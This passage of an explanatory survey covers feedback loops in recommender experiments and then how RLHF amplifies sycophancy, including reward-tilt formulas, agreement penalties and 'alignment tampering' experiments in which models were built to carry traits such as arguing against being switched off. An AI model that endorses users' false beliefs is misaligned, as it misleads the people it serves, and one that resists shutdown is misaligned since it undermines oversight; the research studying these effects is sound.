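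This subtraction assumes that a stronger interest in crime adds the same number of clicks on either page. Google's second design avoids that assumption and doesn't have to wait for the treatment to end. It shows the new version to an additional group made up of different people each day, so their habits come almost entirely from the old version. If these readers click 76 times per 100 visits on the page with extra crime stories, the immediate effect is 76 − 40 = 36 and the learned change is 90 − 76 = 14. This learned change is larger than the one measured in the post-period because readers who have become more interested in crime find more of it on this page.

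Google used the second design to track ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved toward a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on. Partly because of these results, Google halved the number of ads in its mobile search interface over two years. A short test could have favored more ads, because people only later learn to ignore them and click less.

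### When the recommender learns too

In a post-period, both groups are supposed to get the same treatment. But two groups using the same personalized recommender can still see different feeds, because it has learned from what each group did during the experiment.

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) found signs of this on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform had 28 celebrities record videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user once they had received one. The study compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Of the first group, 18.5% received one of the videos, compared with 2.3% of the second.

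The reminders seem to have kept people awake. The first group spent 14.75% more time on the app at night that week and 2.18% more time overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, its night use was still 3.6% higher.

The two groups' feeds also differed after the campaign. The share of recommended videos that were about games was about 4% higher in the first group, while the share about books was about 2% lower. The categories that gained the most had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign. In almost every category, people also played a larger fraction of the videos they were shown. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had learned from people's responses to the campaign and was choosing better videos for them.

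The users may have changed as well. People who had got used to staying up late might also play more of what they were shown. The platform's ranking takes the time of day into account, so more use at night could by itself change the mix of videos. Luo and colleagues consider a general attachment to the platform unlikely, because the time people spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, did not change, but they can't fully exclude it.

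The platform could have isolated any change in users by showing both groups the same videos for a while, or by having the recommender ignore everything it learned during the campaign. Without such a test, the lasting gap in night use includes the effect of changes in the recommender as well as any change in the users.

### Ratings that pull other ratings

Some websites predict how many stars a user will give an item and display the prediction before the user rates it. People's judgments tend to move toward a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested for anchoring in three laboratory experiments (*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, 2013). In two of them, participants rated television programs immediately after watching them. Participants' ratings moved toward the displayed predictions. The effect was linear,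 meaning that shifting the prediction twice as far moved the ratings twice as far.

Suppose that ratings move 20% of the way toward the prediction shown (an invented figure). A viewer who would have given a program 3 stars sees a prediction of 4 and gives it 3.2. The prediction was wrong by a full star, but the measured error is only 0.8, so the recommender looks more accurate than it is. If the recommender then learns to predict 3.2 and shows this to a similar viewer, that viewer gives 3.04. The error shrinks with each round, but it would have disappeared after the first if the site had hidden its prediction.

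These experiments measured feedback, not necessarily enjoyment. The prediction may have made the viewer like the program more or only pick a higher number, and the recommender receives the same rating either way. In the group's later work, *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019) investigates whether other ways of displaying ratings reduce the bias, and *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences* compares personal predictions with the average ratings that many shops display.

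### Changing the order of political posts

Most experiments on social media feeds have measured political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change substantially altered the political content people saw and lowered their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes. The experiment therefore changed behavior that a feed algorithm can learn from, without detectably changing the opinions that critics of these algorithms worry about.

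However, the participants had already been using the ranked feed. If it had influenced them earlier, switching it off might not reverse the effect. Gauthier and colleagues tested this possibility on X in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. They paid active US users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 had been using the ranked feed.

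The table shows the effect, in standard deviations, of assigning people to the other feed compared with leaving them where they were. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 55th percentile.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
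| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conservative share of followed accounts | +0.17 | +0.01 (not significant) |

Switching the ranking on made people's views more conservative on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching it off had no significant effect on them, although about three times as many people took part in that comparison. Neither change made people more partisan or more hostile to the other party. The shift in views seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

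The study also measured feedback, namely which accounts people followed. The researchers could check this for 2,387 participants. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed raised the share following at least one conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%. These new follows also changed what their chronological feeds would contain. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for those who had not. A chronological feed is not a neutral baseline for someone who has used the ranked one, because it includes posts from accounts that the ranking led them to follow.

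Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why switching the ranking off had so little effect. It might also explain why leaving Facebook altogether before the 2018 election reduced polarization, since people who leave also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow. But the people on the chronological feed had chosen it, so they may differ from other users. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but differences in personality could still contribute.

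Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report another null result in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built an imitation of YouTube and varied how partisan its recommendations were in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes and then answered questions about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues found no detectable polarizing effect on attitudes. This is good evidence against a large effect from a single session of slanted recommendations, but not against a gradual effect over months.

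The order of posts can affect hostility between parties. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's ranked feed. This changed how people felt about the parties. The researchers chose posts likely to have this effect, whereas the study of X's own algorithm tested the ranking that users normally got.

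### Performative power

Each of these experiments tests one change to a platform. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of how far a platform could move its users with any of the changes available to it:

P = max over f of (1/n) × Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here n is the number of users, and z(u) is some fact about user u under the current system, such as hours of political video watched. z_f(u) is what that fact would be if the platform made change f, and dist measures how far apart z(u) and z_f(u) are. The formula averages this distance over all users for each possible change and takes the largest average.

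Because P is a maximum, the effect of any single change gives a lower bound. In the X experiment, for example, one available change raised the share of people on the chronological feed who follow a conservative account by 3.7 percentage points, which implies a performative power of at least about 0.037 over that outcome. This bound is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.5 to 7 points.

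A null result doesn't imply that P is zero. If a change leads one user to watch an hour more of political video and another to watch an hour less, the average effect is zero, but the average distance is one hour. An experiment that compares group averages would miss this. A change that nobody tested could also have a larger effect.

Outsiders can sometimes find a lower bound on a system's influence without running an experiment. Hardt and colleagues use an earlier study of search advertising, which estimated that moving an ad from the second position to the first adds 0.0048 clicks per showing. Ads in the second position get about 0.0233, so the increase is about 21%. The search engine can therefore change what people click on by at least this much by swapping the two ads. The calculation assumes that the ads one person sees don't affect what another person clicks on.

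Performative power also limits what a platform can gain by steering people. When a platform deploys a new prediction model, the model's error is its error on existing data plus any change caused by people responding to it. If performative power is low and small changes in the data cause only small changes in the error, that change must be small. The platform then does about as well by fitting a model to existing data as by making its users more predictable. In the theoretical market that Hardt and colleagues analyze, personalization increases a monopoly's performative power, while competition between two firms with interchangeable services can reduce performative power to zero.

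A high value doesn't imply that the platform uses its power, that the change lasts, or that it harms anyone. The swapped ads change clicks without necessarily changing what anyone wants to buy. To measure power over preferences, z would have to describe something like clicks in a post-period. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that the measure can apply both to actions a platform might plausibly take and to the effects of actions it has already taken.

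### Time, dropout and contact between groups

Early feedback can be misleading. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes an experiment in which Microsoft changed a mail button on msn.com. People clicked on it at first, perhaps to find out whether it still worked, and stopped once they had learned what it did. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine whose results get worse. People use it more at first because they have to search again, but some eventually give up on it. A system trained on only the first few weeks of such data would learn to favor changes like these.

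A longer experiment can capture slow effects, but more users may leave before it ends. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, shows with a mathematical model that a new algorithm can change the mix of users who stay. Until that mix settles, experiment results are biased estimates of the algorithm's long-term performance.

In the X study, 22.7% of the people who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of the others. If the additional dropouts were mostly liberals, the remaining group would look more conservative even if nobody had changed their mind. Gauthier and colleagues checked for this with Lee bounds, a method that removes people from the group with fewer dropouts until the two rates are equal. At these overall rates, that would mean removing about 2% of those who remained in that group. Removing the highest scorers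 in one calculation and the lowest in another gives the range of effects that are possible given the dropout. Gauthier and colleagues report that selective dropout does not explain their results.

The groups in an experiment can also affect each other. On the Chinese video platform, a single recommender learned from both groups, so the sleep reminders may have changed the control group's feeds too. Luo and colleagues expect this to make the measured effect too small. They also expect the distortion to be limited, since only a tenth of users were in the treatment group and the platform bases personal recommendations mainly on each user's own history.

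Experiments on a small fraction of users don't measure how the people who supply the content would react to a full rollout. Hohnhold and colleagues warn that assigning different ads to different users can't show how advertisers would respond. Similarly, political activists may write different posts if a platform changes its ranking for everyone, but they have little reason to adapt to a ranking that only a few thousand people see.

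### Who can run these experiments

A platform's employees can assign millions of users to different recommenders and measure effects as small as a fraction of a percent, as Netflix's did. But academics who work with a platform depend on what it chooses to share. The Chinese platform, for example, did not tell Luo and colleagues how strongly it had boosted the sleep reminders.

Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's cooperation, so the company had no say in the study, but they had a smaller sample and relied mostly on participants' own reports of which feed they had used. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time. X could also have changed its algorithm during the study without telling the researchers. Outside researchers also can't reset a platform's recommender or retrain it with an experiment's data left out, so they can't separate what the users learned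 from what the recommender learned about them.

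## How a preference for agreement becomes sycophancy in a trained model

Chatbots are in one way easier to study than recommender platforms, because some of the comparison data used to train them is public, as are some reward models. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used one such dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, to test whether raters favor answers that match the user's views.

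*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then used these features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. It predicted the choice correctly for 71.3% of new pairs, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a rater's choice, although raters also favored truthful answers. With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

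In another experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and crowdworkers chose between a persuasive answer that endorsed it and one that explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher for almost half of the hardest ones.

Optimizing against that reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's opinion of a text and to repeat the user's mistakes. But best-of-N sampling with the same reward model made an earlier Claude model less likely to repeat mistakes. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. The raters' preference for agreement alone cannot explain these results.

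### How optimization changes the share of agreeing answers

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which optimization makes a model more sycophantic. In the paper's analysis, the model gains reward from a bias the raters already have and doesn't change what they want.

They start with a finished reward model. Let k = 1/β be the optimization strength, where β is the price of drifting from the starting model in RLHF, so a lower price means stronger optimization. The best possible policy then gives each answer y the probability

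P(y after training) = P(y at the start) × e^(k·r(y)) / Z

where r(y) is the answer's reward and Z is the average of e^(k·r) over the starting model's answers. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that grows with its reward, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with a user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The agreement rate after training is the average of A × e^(k·r) over the starting model's answers, divided by Z. Subtracting the original rate gives

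change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(k·r)) / Z

The covariance is positive if agreeing answers have larger weights on average than correcting ones. The formula also works for any other trait of an answer, such as its length.

Because A has only two values, the formula can be written in terms of two groups of answers:

change in agreement rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of starting answers that agree, m₁ is the average weight of those answers, and m₀ is the average weight of the correcting ones. Suppose 30% of a model's starting answers agree with a false belief, agreeing answers get a reward of 1.0, correcting answers get 0.5, and the optimization strength is 1.

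| | Agreeing answers | Correcting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share at the start | 30% | 70% |
| Reward | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 2.72 | 1.65 |
| Share × weight | 0.82 | 1.15 |
| Share after training | 41% | 59% |

The rate rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1.65) / 1.97, or about 11 percentage points. An optimization strength of 5 would raise it to 84%. But training has little to amplify when the starting model rarely gives up the facts to please a user. If only 1% of the starting answers had agreed, a strength of 1 would raise the rate to just 1.6%.

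Best-of-N sampling follows a similar formula:

change in agreement rate = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Only the ranking matters here, not the size of the lead. In the example, any agreeing answer beats any correcting one, so the best of four answers will agree unless all four are corrections. The agreement rate is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, and it would be the same if agreeing answers led by only 0.01 points.

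When optimization is weak, e^(k·r) is close to 1 + k·r, and the RLHF formula becomes

change in agreement rate ≈ k × p(1 − p) × reward tilt

The reward tilt is the average reward for answers that agree with the false belief minus the average for answers that correct it. In the example, the tilt is 0.5, and the approximation gives a rise of 10.5 points instead of 11.4.

Under stronger optimization, a few extreme scores can outweigh the averages. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 3. The tilt, or difference in average score, is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 in favor of agreement. From a starting rate of 30%, an optimization strength of 0.5 raises agreement to 34%, but a strength of 2 lowers it to 7% because the high-scoring corrections become much more likely.

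### From raters' choices to a reward tilt

The tilt has to come from the comparisons that trained the reward model. Shapira and colleagues trace it to mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Their bias statistic is

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these log-odds equal the difference between the two answers' scores. If that formula describes the raters exactly and the reward model learns from unlimited data, B therefore equals the reward tilt. A tilt of 0.5, as in the worked example, would arise if raters preferred the agreeing answer in 62% of every kind of mixed pair.

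Raters can choose agreement in most mixed pairs without producing a positive tilt. This can happen when all agreeing answers are equally good, while most corrections are curt and a few are excellent.

| Type of correction | Share of corrections | Raters prefer the agreeing answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 90% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Excellent | 10% | 1% | −4.60 |
| Average | | 54% | −0.09 |

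Raters choose agreement 54% of the time, but the tilt is slightly negative because only a large difference in scores can explain a 99% loss. With a strength of 1, training would cut the agreement rate from 30% to about 4%.

In the paper's proof, the agreeing answers vary instead. Most of them win narrowly, and a few lose badly, perhaps because they endorse something dangerous. With the same percentages, the tilt is again −0.09, but this time, by the paper's formula, training at an optimization strength of 1 raises agreement from 30% to 37%, because the model drops the terrible answers and gives the other agreeing answers more often. A negative tilt therefore guarantees a fall in sycophancy only when optimization is weak enough.

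Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a tilt of −0.07. They also prove a limit on how far the two can diverge:

tilt ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the choice probabilities for mixed pairs, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is three percentage points, a B above 0.33 guarantees a positive tilt.

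### Measuring the tilt

Shapira and colleagues tested how common a positive tilt is by adding pressure from the user to factual questions. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In another, the user responds to the model's answer by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user's position and 64 that put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with open reward models trained on human comparisons.

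The average reward was higher for correction on most prompts, but it was higher for agreement on roughly 30 to 40% of them. That share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the sign of the tilt predicted the effect of optimization. They split the prompts by sign and applied best-of-N sampling to a different language model, which had no instruction to agree or disagree. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive tilt and fell on the others. This shows that a tilt measured on answers written under instruction can carry over to the answers another model gives without it, although some connection was to be expected because the same reward model measured the tilt and picked the answers.

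They also found that a published model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the model it started from. This is weaker evidence for the theory, because they didn't train the model and so didn't control its reward.

A positive tilt doesn't prove that raters favored agreement. A reward model that couldn't distinguish true answers from false ones might score the agreeing answers higher about half the time by chance. The instructions may also have made the language of the agreeing answers more encouraging, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the questions have no factual answer, such as one in which the user asks the chatbot for its favorite color and suggests blue.

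### The smallest penalty that prevents a rise

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction to the reward. They require that the trained model agree with a false belief no more often than the starting model did. Of all the policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. They prove that there is exactly one, and that RLHF produces it if the reward on prompts containing a false belief is changed to

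r − λA

This agreement penalty subtracts λ from the reward of every agreeing answer, which multiplies its weight by e^(−kλ). The agreement rate after training becomes

p·e^(−kλ)·m₁ / (p·e^(−kλ)·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

This equals the starting rate, p, when e^(−kλ)·m₁ = m₀. Solving for λ gives

λ = (1/k) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀, since agreement wouldn't have risen anyway. In the worked example, λ is ln(2.72 / 1.65) = 0.5. Agreeing and correcting answers then both earn 0.5, and agreement stays at 30%. A penalty of 0.3 would let it rise to 34%, while a penalty of 1 would reduce it to 21%.

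The penalty changes the result of ordinary RLHF as little as possible. It reduces the weight of all agreeing answers by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay as RLHF would have set them, as do those of the corrections. Training can still make both kinds of answer clearer or more polite, but the model continues to endorse the false belief 30% of the time.

Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the result might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps the average agreement rate across all false-belief prompts from rising. This guarantee is much weaker, because agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. For example, suppose two equally common prompts both start at a rate of 30%, but one has a tilt of 0.5 and the other a tilt of −0.5. Without a penalty,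 training at a strength of 1 would move them to 41% and 21%, an average of 31%. A penalty of just 0.05 brings the average back to 30% but leaves the first prompt at 40%. This offsetting could matter in practice, because most of the prompts in the paper's measurements had a negative tilt.

The paper doesn't test the penalty in training. It cites Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) as evidence that the approach works. They trained a linear probe, a small classifier, to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its score from the reward. They then asked a chatbot for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user loved or hated the poem, and kept the highest-reward answer from up to 32 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion with the original reward and less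 with the penalized one. However, they used best-of-N sampling rather than training the chatbot, their sycophancy score was continuous, and they hadn't calculated the penalty from the paper's later formula. They left the effect on the answers' general quality for future work.

The penalty also requires a reliable agreement detector. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a polite answer can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may exploit its errors, as the agent in the simulated apple-collecting world did. Developers must also know which prompts contain a false belief. If they penalized agreement on every prompt, the model would learn to contradict users who are right.

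### When raters prefer agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction into account in studying three preference datasets. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers were asked to pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who try two chatbots side by side. For Community Alignment, which is meant for studying diverse values, raters in five countries choose among four answers.

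An AI grader identified the user's claims in almost 42,000 examples, judged whether each claim was valid, and scored how far each answer agreed with it, from a strong challenge to an explicit endorsement. The gap in the following table is the percentage of comparisons in which the chosen answer agreed more than the other answer, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

| Type of claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
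|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +12.1 | +11.1 | −3.2 |

Much of the preference for agreement concerned claims that deserved agreement. The overall gap remained positive in all three datasets when two other AI models did the grading. For claims that called for correction, the gap varied widely between datasets and also depended on how open the user seemed to disagreement. When a Chatbot Arena user made an invalid claim but invited criticism, voters slightly favored the less agreeable answer, by 3.5 points.

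Some of these differences may be noise, since some of the paper's categories have little more than 100 comparisons. Community Alignment's raters may not reliably reject false claims, even though its overall gap is small. Among those in the United States, the gap for invalid factual claims was +10.1.

The study's graders also flagged answers that failed to challenge a claim when they should have. Pairs in which only one answer had this fault come closest to the theory's mixed pairs. In these pairs, raters chose the faulty answer about 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment. The flags are uncertain. Although the main grader matched human judgments on about 92% of test items, it flagged 42% of answers in the preference data, while the other two graders flagged 31% and 32%.

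*ELEPHANT* (2025) examines 1,404 requests for personal advice from three other preference datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. So raters can reward warmth without rewarding agreement with a mistaken premise.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. Someone who believes that muscle turns into fat may ask a chatbot about it and then prefer an answer that agrees. A separate rater is less likely to share the belief. The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used in its GPT‑4o update came from users rating replies to their own messages.

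The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on their own conversations, fits this conjecture. But the overall gap was larger in HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers only imagined being the user, and the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive. Using separate raters doesn't entirely remove the bias, since the crowdworkers whom Sharma and colleagues asked about misconceptions were not the users who held them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset with 2,582 prompts for which at least ten people rated the answers. A direct test could use prompts like these to compare the prompt writer's choice with other people's choices between the same answers.

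### From preference data to trained models

Together, the findings of Shapira and colleagues and Bhattacharjee and colleagues imply that developers can't predict sycophancy from an overall preference for agreement. That preference may come mostly from cases where the user was right, but the effect of training depends on how the reward model scores answers to users who were wrong. Developers therefore need to measure how much the reward model favors agreement with false claims, separately for different kinds of claim.

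Even a weak preference for agreement can have a large effect when training is strong. If raters chose the agreeing answer in 58% of all mixed pairs, roughly the rate in HH-RLHF when only one answer was at fault, the tilt would be about 0.32. Training at a strength of 1 would then raise agreement from 30% to 37%, and training at a strength of 5 would raise it to 68%.

Comparisons in which the user is right could also contribute to sycophancy. A reward model that can't tell valid claims from false ones may learn from these comparisons to reward agreement in general, including with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they didn't train a model on the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues measured the tilt toward agreement in finished reward models, but didn't trace it to particular comparisons. To test the possibility directly, researchers could train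 reward models on comparisons with different mixes of valid and false claims, then measure each model's tilt.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a training experiment on prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, with AI judges in place of human raters. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. For each value, they trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter model with a judge that emphasized it and another with a judge that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. The difference grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000, as the theory would predict for a reward that favors agreement. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

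Tests of published models also show changes in both directions. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, using three benchmarks. Training on preferences raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. These results are compatible with a reward tilt that varies between prompts, although the study didn't measure it.

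Sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their final level before preference training began, after the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Other chatbots had written many of those examples, and feedback from their own raters may have made those chatbots sycophantic. In models like these, an agreement penalty that only keeps sycophancy from rising above its level at the start of preference training would leave most of it in place.

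## Separating the effects of a model's outputs, its raters and its reward model

A trait can grow stronger during RLHF because raters like it, because the model's answers happened to be better when they showed it, or because the reward model gave answers with the trait higher scores from the start. Developers need to know the cause to choose a remedy. Replacing the raters, for example, won't help if the problem lies in the answers they compare.

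Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, split the process that produces a comparison into steps:

P(prompt, answers, choice) = P(prompt) × P(answers | prompt) × P(choice | prompt, answers)

Only the last factor describes the raters. The middle one describes whatever wrote the answers, often the model in training. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability wasn't relevant to these prompts. The dataset's developers had told a language model to write answers reflecting diverse values, so it raised the subject where nobody had asked about it. The low win rate is therefore weak evidence that the raters didn't care about the environment, especially since three-quarters of them identified as politically center or left. But a reward model trained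 on these comparisons might mark down answers that emphasize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

### A model whose better answers carried an unwanted trait

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied a more extreme case in *Alignment Tampering*. They define alignment tampering as a model in training influencing its own preference data so that RLHF strengthens an undesired behavior. To produce an example, they built a 7-billion-parameter model whose helpful, safe answers tended to mention AI, whether or not it was relevant, while its answers that didn't mention AI tended to be poor. This pattern was strongest when the prompt contained a certain common phrase. The researchers created the link between quality and mentioning AI themselves. Despite the name, the experiment doesn't involve a model that plans to change its training.

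They then applied standard RLHF. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers formed a training pair. To check the rankings, 20 people picked the best and worst answers for about 1,000 prompts.

| Which answer mentioned AI | GPT-4.1's choices | Human raters' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred one | 41.21% | 36.05% |
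| Only the rejected one | 0.12% | 1.31% |
| Both | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| Neither | 55.55% | 58.41% |

When GPT-4.1 compared answers with similar content, it preferred the one without the word 79.4% of the time. It had been choosing answers that contained the word because they were better. From the earlier figures alone, a developer might conclude that raters like to read about AI, because a comparison records which answer won but not why.

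The reward model trained on these pairs learned to favor mentions of AI. On 1,000 new pairs with similar content, it scored the answer that mentioned AI higher 76.9% of the time, with an average lead of 0.61 points. Training with either PPO or DPO raised the share of answers mentioning AI from about 19% to 100%. The PPO run used a very small penalty for drifting from the starting model (β = 0.001), which did little to limit the increase.

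The researchers also built models with nine other traits, including promoting Nike, praising militarism and arguing against being switched off. Best-of-N sampling strengthened all nine.

### Two experiments that separate the causes

In the main experiment, the model's answers linked the trait to quality and the reward model favored the trait. Either could have caused the rise, so Hahm and colleagues tested each without the other.

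One experiment kept the model but replaced its reward model with four published ones that had not been trained on the model's answers. On pairs with similar content, all four usually preferred the answer that didn't mention AI. But best-of-N sampling with any of them made mentions of AI more common. The scores from one of the four, Skywork-Reward, show why.

| Answers scored by Skywork-Reward | With the word "AI" | Without it | Difference |
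|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with similar content | 3.18 | 7.70 | −4.52 |
| The built model's own answers | −6.34 | −37.4 | +31.1 |

The word lowered the score by about 4.5 points when content was similar. But the built model's answers with the word were so much better that they still scored about 31 points higher than those without it. A reward model can therefore strengthen a trait that it does not itself reward, if answers with that trait also tend to be better.

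Picking the best of several answers can make mentions of AI more common even when the quality gap is smaller. In a version where answers mentioning AI were only slightly better, the best of 16 answers mentioned AI 33.2% of the time, compared with 11.0% for a single answer. When the two kinds of answer were about equally good, mentions of AI didn't become more common.

In the other experiment, Hahm and colleagues kept the skewed comparisons but replaced the model with two others, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, which they fine-tuned on ordinary conversations. Best-of-N sampling with an independent reward model didn't increase these models' use of the word "AI", which suggests that their better answers were no more likely to contain it. The researchers then trained reward models on the skewed comparisons and used those reward models to train Qwen and Llama with PPO. The share of answers mentioning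 AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama.

This is evidence that biased comparisons can be enough on their own, but weaker evidence than the first experiment's. The figures compare each model with itself before training, not with a copy trained on unbiased comparisons, so PPO may have caused some of the rise. On 500 test prompts, the number used in the main experiment, Llama's increase would be only 20 answers.

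These results don't show how much each cause contributed to the original rise from 19% to 100%. The first experiment used best-of-N sampling and the second used PPO on different models, so their effects can't simply be added. A direct test would combine linked and unlinked answers with skewed and unskewed reward models, using the same training method.

Mixing skewed pairs with data from other sources may not weaken their effect. Hahm and colleagues added skewed pairs to the ordinary HH-RLHF dataset and trained reward models on the mixtures. When 5% of the pairs were skewed, best-of-N sampling strengthened the trait about as much as it had with the original skewed dataset.

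### How often the trait wins

Best-of-N results can also show how strongly selection favors a trait. If a share p of a model's answers has the trait and those answers always win, as in the earlier example with agreeing answers, the rate among selected answers is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the trait made no difference to selection, the rate would stay at p. The table compares this formula with the reported results for two of the built models. One linked quality to the trait on all prompts. The other, based on Llama-3.1-8B, did so mainly on prompts containing the trigger phrase.

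| N | Link on all prompts: reported | If the trait always won | Link depends on phrase: reported | If the trait always won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% | 38.6% | 42.8% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% | 55.4% | 67.3% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% | 66.4% | 89.3% |
| 16 | 97.2% | over 99.9% | 78.2% | 98.9% |

The first model's results are close to the maximum, so answers with the trait won most of the time when they were available. The second model's result is 21 points below the maximum at N = 16, but this doesn't prove that such answers often lost, because the formula assumes that p is the same for every prompt. If half the prompts produced the trait in 48.8% of answers and the other half never did, the average would still be 24.4%, but the rate could not exceed 50% even if the trait always won.

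A developer who keeps all the candidate answers doesn't need this assumption. They can count the prompts for which at least one candidate had the trait, then check how often the selected answer had it.

### Detection and attempted remedies

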